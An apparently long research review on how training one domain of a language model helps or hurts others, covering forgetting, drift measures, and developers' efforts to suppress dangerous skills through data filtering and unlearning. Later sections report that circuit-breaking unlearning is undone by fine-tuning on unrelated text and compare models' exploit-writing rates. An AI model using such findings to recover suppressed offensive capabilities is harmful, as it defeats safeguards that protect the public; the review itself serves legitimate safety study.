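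A side experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the same kind of maths training to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points, whereas the original model's had fallen by 1.8. They describe the two results as consistent because maths gained about 5 points more than the other domains in both cases. But the change of sign matters more for predicting whether an untargeted domain will improve or get worse.

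Cheng and colleagues reported the version of each model with the highest average score across all the tests, including those outside the trained domain. This favours versions that transferred well. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened as maths training went on, so a version from late in training would probably have looked worse.

Later work confirms that the training domain makes a large difference, and *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing training problems partly by how much they help other domains. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), maths training helped every other domain. Training on the other domains didn't help maths and sometimes hurt it, whereas in the earlier experiment maths gained easily. Writing database queries showed almost no transfer to or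 from other domains. The paper compares guaranteed minimum accuracies, not ordinary scores, which may explain some of the disagreement. Maths training seems to help other domains reliably, but whether other training helps maths seems to depend on the model and the test.

### A better pretrained model

Pretraining covers many subjects at once, so a larger model, or one with better data, can improve at all of them. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains give a rough idea of how broad this effect is. The 32-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on 16 of 17 tests, averaging 54.2 against 43.3, even though it made two passes through the training problems and the smaller model made three. On IFEval, which measures instruction following and wasn't among the trained domains, the larger model scored 55.5 and the smaller one 35.8. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which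 trained models to solve security challenges, also found that larger models did consistently better.

This makes transfer hard to see in commercial models, because a new release can combine better pretraining with more programming practice.

### Enough successes to learn from

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. In the common methods, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to favour. With eight attempts, each succeeding with probability q and marked only as pass or fail, the chance that a group teaches the model nothing is

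q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that 43% of groups aren't useful when the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and 66% aren't when it succeeds on 5%. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%. So if programming practice raised a model's success rate on security exercises from 1% to 10%, the share of useful groups would rise from 8% to 57%, and the model would learn from the same exercises about seven times as often.

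Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with a Llama model that almost never succeeded in the simulated laboratory and stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning there. They could use the model for experiments on that environment only after it had imitated expert demonstrations. A very low starting point doesn't always prevent learning, since the same model also began near zero on a simulated shopping site and reached 34% after 20 steps of training.

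The office-work project had similar trouble. The original model fully completed only 17% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. The researchers first trained it to imitate Kimi's attempts, then gave it partial credit for each requirement it met. They also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for effort, such as using several tools. With partial or effort credit, 83% of tasks produced some reward. Partial credit therefore reduces the need for skills learned elsewhere, but it doesn't help when the model can't meet any requirement.

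In both projects, the missing skill came from demonstrations in the same domain. It is reasonable to infer from the arithmetic that programming practice could also supply a skill missing in security tasks. If so, each kind of training would strengthen the other's effect, and a developer would be wrong to credit a rise in scores to the security exercises alone.

### Do small models predict large ones?

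Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than the ones OpenAI or Anthropic sell. The patterns were similar at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is weak evidence that they hold in larger models. Hu and colleagues also compared sizes within families of released models and found that gains in the trained domain grew more with size than gains in other domains. They attribute this to overfitting, but they compared only a small number of models, which weren't designed for this comparison.

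The largest of these experiments comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and so has an interest in showing that small, carefully made datasets work. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six benchmarks tested. On DeepSWE, where the model adds new features to existing projects, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for whole systems that can take hours to build, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one, although none of the training tasks was nearly as long. Neither benchmark existed when the team collected its training tasks.

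All of this is transfer within programming, so it is weak evidence about distant domains, but it suggests why transfer might be larger in strong models. The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of the 137 tests and therefore the task. A model this close to success needs only slightly better habits to pass, while a weak model with the same improvement might go from meeting a third of the requirements to meeting half and still score zero.

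Transfer could also be weaker in frontier models because their developers have already trained them on many domains, which may leave less unused knowledge to bring out. Their training runs also use far more than 1,700 tasks, and nobody outside the companies knows whether gains in other domains keep growing at that scale or level off. It therefore seems safer to assume that domains help each other in frontier models when they share skills and draw on familiar knowledge than to assume a gain of any particular number of points.

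### From programming to security

The experiments published in 2025 found little or no gain on security tasks from programming practice, although by the reasoning above security should be a good candidate. The web has many vulnerability reports and explanations of old attacks, much of the work is programming, and success usually depends more on reasoning than on recalling facts.

*Cyber-Zero* tested two models that other researchers had trained for software engineering. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none. The 32-billion-parameter model did worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size without the software training, on every benchmark. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software training, because the software model started from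 a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also states that training centred on code fails to transfer effectively to security.

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports an experiment closer to an ablation. While training a model to detect vulnerabilities, the researchers added a public set of about 17,000 worked solutions in maths, programming and science. Neither the full set nor the programming part helped. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen plenty of similar material in pretraining. If so, the experiment tested the effect of adding more of the same kind of material. It does not settle whether long practice at difficult programming tasks would help.

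There is better evidence for transfer in the other direction, from security to ordinary programming. In *SecureVibe* (2026), models trained to write code without security holes also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary bug fixing. Security skills also transfer between programming languages. In *CyberForge* (2026), training on vulnerabilities planted in C and C++ programs improved scores on a benchmark written entirely in Go, JavaScript and Python for all six combinations of models tested. If security training improves ordinary programming, the two domains presumably share skills, so training on ordinary programming probably improves security skills too.

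The weak results from 2025 can be reconciled with Anthropic's claim that security skill emerged from general improvements. One conjecture is that programming practice could do nothing visible for a 7-billion-parameter model but help a frontier model a great deal, because the frontier model already knows how attacks work. In the earlier example, an exploit took six programming steps and two security steps. If a small model gets each security step right only 5% of the time, raising its programming accuracy from 80% to 95% per step would lift its success rate on the whole exploit from 0.07% to 0.18%, which no benchmark would detect. The same improvement took the stronger model from 13% to 36%. If this conjecture is right, transfer to security should appear once a model's specialised knowledge is good enough.

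The trillion-parameter experiment comes closest to testing that prediction. Two of its benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench 3, include security tasks alongside others such as system administration and data science. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On Terminal-Bench 3, it solved 1 of 74 tasks before training and 8 of the 66 that ran properly afterward. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison is less reliable because an outside tester measured the score before training. More importantly, Mehta and colleagues report only totals, so the security tasks may have contributed a lot to these gains or nothing at all.

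No published experiment seems to have trained a model of that size only on programming and then measured its ability to write exploits. The most expensive part of such an experiment is already done, since both the original Kimi model and the version trained on 1,700 programming tasks exist. Someone with access to both could run them on CyberGym under identical conditions and compare their scores.

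## Why do scores fall on tasks that training left alone?

Training on one domain can also make a model worse at others. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, training on maths or programming lowered scores in law, medicine and finance. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. Often, though, the model still knows what it used to know, and its scores fall only because it has picked up a habit that gets its answers marked wrong.

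### How training on one task changes the others

A language model uses the same parameters for every task. Each training step moves them in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples, whatever that does to other tasks. For a small step,

change in another task's error ≈ −η × (g_new · g_other).

Here η is the size of the step, and each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast that task's error would rise as each parameter increased. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the other task's error falls, which is called transfer. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the error rises, which is called forgetting. Training on examples of the other task would correct the damage, but without them small losses can add up over many steps.

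Nobody can follow this through billions of parameters, so researchers often measure how far the model's answers have moved instead. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where p(y) is the probability of answer y before training, q(y) is its probability afterward, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if answers that used to be common have become rare.

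Two models can be equally good at a new task even if training changed them by very different amounts. Suppose a model has to name an even digit, and at first it answers 4 in 60% of cases, 8 in 20% and an odd digit in 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any even digit might change these shares to 73.5%, 24.5% and 2%, a divergence of 0.30 from the original model. Fine-tuning on examples whose answer is always 8 might change them to 1%, 97% and 2%, a divergence of 2.60. Both models are now right 98% of the time, but the second model's divergence is almost nine times as large.

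Drift can occur when a habit spreads to tasks where it does harm. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two maths-trained models to write a resignation email, but first to repeat the request word for word with nothing before it. One model had been trained to imitate long worked solutions. Although it presumably could still write an email, it began by writing out its reasoning, which broke the rule, and then went in circles for more than 3,000 tokens.

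### Lost knowledge or changed behaviour?

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests to separate these cases. They sort a model's abilities into three groups. CAN covers what the model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts or solving problems. WILL covers what it does by default, including how long its answers are and which requests it refuses. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, keeps to a format and uses tools.

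They trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on mixtures of general material and either law or medicine. The largest, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, looked unharmed by legal training on the usual tests. Its knowledge score rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%. But its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. (All of these changes are relative to the original model's score, so a drop from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.)

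The biggest changes in behaviour came from supervised fine-tuning. After legal training, the Gemma models' knowledge scores fell by 11.3% on average, while their willingness to attempt requests with missing information fell by 54.9%. For Llama, the figures were 4.3% and 17.5%. Both families also wrote much shorter answers, which some lawyers might prefer. Thede and colleagues count this as forgetting but acknowledge that not every such change is harmful.

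The separation isn't perfect, because the CAN scores also come from tests with fixed prompts and marking rules. A model that starts refusing questions, or answering them in the wrong form, can lose marks for knowledge it still has. Training on contracts could lower a model's score on a security test in the same way.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems

The clearest comparison of training methods comes from Huan and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by imitating the larger Qwen3-32B's worked solutions, but only those with correct answers. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

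| Average score on four tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, spotting false claims) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model's other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

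Both methods greatly improved maths scores, but fine-tuning more than halved the average in the last row. Much of that loss seems to come from changed behaviour. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains made-up information, the fine-tuned copy scored 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable yes or no.

The team also measured drift from the original model. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the KL divergence was 0.283 for a fine-tuned copy and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning copy. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times higher in fine-tuning, so the experiment compares two typical recipes and can't isolate the effect of rewards.

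Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 released reasoning models. In their main comparison, all nine fine-tuned models did worse than their starting models on tasks that need little reasoning, while four of the five reinforcement-learning models improved. This doesn't establish that the training method caused the difference, because seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that already followed instructions well. All five reinforcement-learning models started straight from pretraining, so they had less of that ability to lose. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the fine-tuned model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were nearly equal, but the first result counts as a large loss and the second as a small gain.

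One pair in the audit avoids this problem because both versions of General-Reasoner started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Again, the fine-tuned version got worse on these tasks while the other improved.

### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain in maths:

ΔR(group) = average over the group's tests of (score after − score before) / score before

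Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(maths).

A positive index means that the other tasks improved along with maths. For the copy of Qwen3-14B-Base trained with reinforcement learning, the four maths scores rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. The four tests that need little reasoning rose by 182%, 14%, 9% and 1%, an average of 51.6%. The index is therefore 100 × 51.6 / 176, or about 29.

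Most of this comes from CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be less than 5. A relative gain can be huge when the starting score is low, and a capable 14-billion-parameter model that scores 10% on reading questions is probably answering in the wrong format.

Dividing by the maths gain also makes losses look larger when that gain is small. A third copy imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without its long thinking mode. Its scores on the tests that need little reasoning fell by an average of 45%, compared with 65% for the copy that imitated long solutions. Yet its index was −250, compared with −41 for the other copy, because it had gained much less in maths. The index is useful for telling whether other tasks improved or got worse, but the raw changes are a better guide to how much.

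### Larger models can lose too

Larger models can also get worse at tasks that training didn't target. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. The models improved at maths, including on tests from outside the training set. Programming and science scores barely changed at any size. On zebra puzzles, the larger models got worse as training went on, most noticeably the 14-billion-parameter ones.

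Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive maths training interfered with the kind of reasoning these puzzles need. The answer format may also have lowered scores. Maths answers had to go in a box, but puzzle answers had to go in a structured table between tags, so a model that had practised only the first format could solve a puzzle and still be marked wrong. The size of the fall is also hard to judge, because the paper shows the results only as curves, based on 200 puzzles.

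The flat programming scores conflict with the two studies from June 2025 in which maths training helped programming. The order of the maths problems might explain the difference. Tan and colleagues sorted them from easy to hard, so training ended on the hardest ones. The problems came from one of the June studies, where training only on the harder ones led to lower scores on HumanEval, the programming test that Tan and colleagues also used.

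### The same training, opposite results

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the starting model matters. This team, which is different from the Cheng and colleagues of the previous section, gave two models, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. On 8 of the 14 tests outside maths, one model improved and the other got worse.

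| Test | Qwen3, before and after | Gemma-3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
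| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Some of the eight disagreements are too small to mean much, but in six of them both models' scores moved by more than two points. Even those six may be partly due to chance. The ToolUse scores are all consistent with a test of 97 tasks, and on a test that size Qwen3's drop would be a difference of eight tasks.

The two models differ in earlier training as well as family. Qwen3-14B-Base came straight from pretraining, whereas Gemma-3-12B-IT had already learned to follow instructions and had less to gain from more practice. An experiment with the base and instruction-tuned versions of each family would show whether family or earlier training matters more.

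Results can differ even for the same starting model. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, on nearly the same problems and with very similar settings. Their model's score rose from 69.2 to 70.0 on IFEval and from 35.7 to 40.7 on HaluEval. In the newer experiment, scores fell by 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on HaluEval. The newer run lasted 200 steps, compared with 140, but its scores improved less on the AIME maths tests, so extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

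Testing conditions also affect scores. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7 on ACPBench in the 2025 paper and 54.3 in the 2026 one. Afterward, the scores were almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1. The 55-point planning gain in the 2025 paper therefore came mostly from the model learning to cope with that paper's test setup.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise while fine-tuning forgets?

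Cheng, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on 40,000 worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3 got worse on all 14 tests outside maths, and Qwen3 got worse on 10 of them. On average, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's scores on these tests by 16 points and Gemma-3's by 26, whereas reinforcement learning raised them by 3.4 and 0.9 points. This supports the claim that fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, at least when the model imitates another model's long solutions.

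The claim that reinforcement learning generalises has much less support. Almost all of its average gain comes from CoQA, which scores answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, so a model can score much higher by giving shorter answers. Without CoQA, the average change is +0.5 points for Qwen3 and −1.1 for Gemma-3. Individual scores changed more, rising or falling by as much as 13 points.

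Many of the fine-tuning losses again look like changed behaviour. Both fine-tuned models scored 0.0 on HaluEval, which is hardly possible for a model that answers yes or no. They also scored 0.0 on the Science test, where they may have reached the 4,096-token answer limit while still thinking.

Reinforcement learning produced some failures of the same kind. In one ToolUse task, the original Qwen3 model made a single correct call to a tool for facts about axolotls. The maths-trained version made the same call, but then asked for the result, simulated the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the marking program failed it. The maths-trained version also made an error of judgement on a HaluEval question about which of two magazines started first, where it used the right format but accepted a false answer that the original model had rejected.

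To explain the mixed results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues model an answer as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and the shift carries over to other tasks in proportion to how similar the model's internal features for them are. In the simplest case, with one training problem,

new odds on the other task = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c,

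where c measures the similarity. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to calculate or to recall a fact, and maths training makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of calculating. On another task with c = 0.5, the odds become 3 to 1. If only recall works there, the model will use the right strategy in 25% of its attempts instead of 50%. If only calculation works, the figure rises to 75%. The same training can therefore help one task and hurt another, and a model that starts with different preferences will get different results.

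The team found some evidence for this when it compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, the questions came from six tests on which Qwen3's score had risen. A better check would be whether training made the strategies that work on ToolUse or IFEval less common.

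### Can drift predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. If this works, a developer can estimate forgetting during training without testing any old skills.

Researchers first tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting on a very small neural network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. For the digit task, the network named a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at recognising clothing. A single curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

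Next, they worked out which correct labels would require the least drift and fine-tuned the network on those. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, in this network, where the network ended up mattered more for forgetting than the training method did.

The curve fit the results for language models less closely. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on maths, chemistry or tool use, it explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy measurements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure, which comes from the small network and overstates how well the predictor works for language models.

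One explanation for why models drift less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning is that they train on their own answers, called on-policy data. This keeps a model close to what it already does, whereas a fine-tuning example can pull it toward answers it would almost never have given.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Many developers add a penalty for KL divergence to reinforcement learning, but removing it made little difference to forgetting in most of the experiments. On-policy data is therefore a more likely reason than the penalty that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

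The October 2026 results partly fit KL divergence as a predictor of falling scores. The worked solutions came from a Qwen model, so they were probably further from Gemma-3's usual answers than from Qwen3's, and Gemma-3 lost more from imitating them. But KL divergence is a single number for each training run, so it can't predict both Qwen3's 42-point gain on CoQA and its 7-point loss on IFEval after maths training. At best, a developer can use it to estimate how much scores might fall on average. The developer still has to test a particular domain, such as security, to learn whether it got better or worse.

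### What reduces forgetting?

Adding examples of other tasks to the training data, the obvious remedy, has had mixed results. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with Tulu 3, a large collection of general instructions, the models forgot less in some respects, such as keeping to a format, and more in others, such as maths and refusing unsafe requests. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects. These results may understate how much mixing can help, because Tulu 3 isn't the data that the models originally learned from. The companies that built the models could mix in the original data.

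Extra examples may also protect only the skills they cover. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's maths training, it scored 30.2 on CodeContests, a programming test, compared with 23.6 after maths training alone. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was 56.7, even lower than the 59.6 it got after maths alone.

Another approach is to limit how much training changes the model. A developer can merge the trained model with the original by combining their parameters, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Thede and colleagues found that both methods reduced forgetting, but the settings that best protected old skills also gave the smallest gains in law. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate, their models forgot less but never scored as high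 on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Fine-tuning on a model's own answers seems more promising. Chen and colleagues had the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which substantially reduced forgetting. Having the original model write all the answers before training was not enough. The method takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step, but it still needs a way to check which answers are correct.

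A developer can also repair some of the damage afterward. Thede and colleagues followed fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. This reduced the Llama models' drop in instruction-following score from 13.5% to 1.7%, though their ability to stay consistent over several turns of a conversation recovered only partly. The second stage used 126,000 pairs, so it may have taught some of the instruction-following skill again. But the large recovery in that skill suggests that much of it was still there and that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models used it.

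## What happens when developers hold one domain down on purpose?

Forgetting is usually an accident, but developers sometimes want a model to be worse at one subject, mostly because skill in it is dangerous. Their attempts are evidence about where the skill comes from. If a developer removes the text about a domain and the model loses its skill in that domain and little else, the skill depended on that text. If the skill survives or keeps growing, the model must be getting much of it from elsewhere.

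A developer can intervene at three points, which leave very different things in the model's weights (its parameters):

| Where | What the developer does | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Filters out text about the domain | Only what slipped past the filter or follows from other text |
| Later training | Trains the model to suppress the domain (unlearning), or gives it no practice there | Most of what the model learned in pretraining |
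| Deployment | Blocks requests, sends them to a weaker model, or steers the answers | Everything |

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology text that could help someone build a weapon. They used a Llama model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter dropped every document containing two or more of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main collection and 9.36% in a smaller, more specialised one used at the end of pretraining. For the filtered models, they used some of the remaining text twice so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

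The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions can be answered without knowing the biology, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension didn't decline.

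That result covers abilities unrelated to the filtered domain. The effect on neighbouring domains is more interesting, because a filter that drops documents for containing two words like "pathogen" probably removes some ordinary biology as well.

In Anthropic's study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had first removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They topped up the filtered data so that both models in a pair saw the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

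At that setting, the team found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When they made the filter too aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology. The maths results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

The effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. The choice of filter also mattered. One variant added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the classifiers on labelled test documents, and with that check the weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. So when filtering fails to lower a domain's score, the filter may have missed the text that mattered, and the failure doesn't establish that the skill came from general training.

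In a follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest that filtering whole documents misses a lot. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents containing occasional French phrases. They removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

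The largest model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent reduction in compute was about 30-fold. The 7,000 figure must be an extrapolation, because the models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number. But other tests also clearly showed a loss of medical ability. The model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

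Neither removing tokens nor removing documents could keep reducing the models' ability in medicine without also reducing their ability in biology. In a series of 521-million-parameter models, the researchers removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, removing tokens did less damage to biology than removing documents.

Filtering also had more effect on larger models. The filtered models still got better at medical text as their size increased, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. General improvement therefore helped a little with medical text, but much less than training on it did.

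Companies already filter the training data of some models they release. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which mentions filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies reveal almost nothing about such filtering. If a developer loosened its filter between two models, biology scores could rise without any added biology training, and outsiders would have no way to tell this from general progress.

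### Suppressing a skill after pretraining

Unlearning means trying to remove a skill from a model that already has it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the best unlearning methods. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added parameters to scramble the model's internal activity on harmful text while leaving its activity on harmless text alone. The two approaches looked about equally good in ordinary testing, where both lowered the weapons-related scores and had little effect on general ability.

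The difference appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A model can't learn virology from unrelated articles, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the sensitive material itself, whereas earlier defences applied after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps.

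Another experiment used 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question, but models with circuit breaking still failed, even though the abstract contained the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason about them. Circuit breaking did roughly the reverse, leaving the facts in place but blocking their use.

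A gentler approach is to leave the model's knowledge alone but not train it on tasks in the domain. Claude Opus 5 is an example, if we accept Anthropic's statement that it didn't deliberately train the model on security tasks. On a test of finding unknown flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, and Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model released the month before, did so on 80%. But Mythos 5 hijacked the program on 13 targets, and Opus 5 on only four. The Firefox test showed the same pattern. Opus 5 earned at least partial credit in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

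In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the model's weakness in offensive security partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. That would fit the results, since writing exploits is a specialised skill and finding bugs is closer to everyday programming. But Opus 5 is also cheaper than Mythos 5 and presumably smaller, and the difference in size could produce a similar gap on the hardest tasks. AISI found that an early snapshot of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on company networks, so its weakness doesn't seem to extend to offensive security as a whole.

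Withholding practice did not keep the skill at its old level, and Firefox exploits rose sixfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

### Did Anthropic lower Opus 4.7's security skills?

Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a developer trying to reduce a commercial model's security capabilities. Anthropic mentioned the attempt at launch but didn't describe the method or report whether it worked, so the scores are the only evidence of its effect. Most of the Opus 4.6 figures come from thezvi's summary of the Opus 4.7 system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and the Opus 4.8 figures come from Anthropic's system card for that model.

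| Security test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (practice challenges) | 96% | 96% | not run |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Firefox, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% or 35.2% | 68.8% |
| ExploitBench (average steps completed, out of 16) | not run | 3.66 | 5.45 |

Opus 4.7 was much better at programming than Opus 4.6, scoring 70% against 58% on CursorBench, a coding test run by the company behind the Cursor editor. Its CyberGym score barely changed. The difference of 0.7 points is less than half its standard error, which is about 1.6 points for 1,507 tasks. If better programming normally improves security performance, something may have cancelled the gain, and the deliberate reduction is an obvious candidate.

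The other rows make this less convincing. Cybench was already close to saturated. On the Firefox test, working exploits went from two in 250 attempts to three, which is too small a change to be meaningful, but partial successes rose a lot. They rose to 45.2% according to the summary of the Opus 4.7 card, but to 35.2% for the same model according to the later card. The test covers only 50 kinds of crash, so luck could explain the smaller rise, but it's hard to read either figure as a reduction.

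The apparent standstill on CyberGym also depends on a revised score for Opus 4.6. Anthropic originally reported 66.6, then raised it to 73.8 after changing the test setup to bring out more of the model's security skill. Compared with the original score, Opus 4.7 would seem to have gained 6.5 points.

Opus 4.8 then improved on most of these tests. This could be because Anthropic stopped suppressing the model's security skills, or because of an ordinary upgrade. The security chapter of the Opus 4.8 card doesn't mention whether the company repeated the effort. The improvement also wasn't general, since Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal on the test of finding unknown flaws in open-source software.

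At most, these scores support a modest reduction that roughly offset the benefit of better programming on one test. They are almost as consistent with an attempted reduction that had no effect. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the attempted reduction, if it has one.

Meanwhile, one of the model's general improvements made it more useful for security work. XBOW, a company that sells automated break-in testing, measured how well the model could read what was on a screen. According to the launch announcement, the model's score rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, and XBOW could now use it for a class of work it couldn't before. A developer can therefore hold down a model's knowledge of exploits and still make it better at attacks by improving its ability to read a screen.

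### Restricting a finished model

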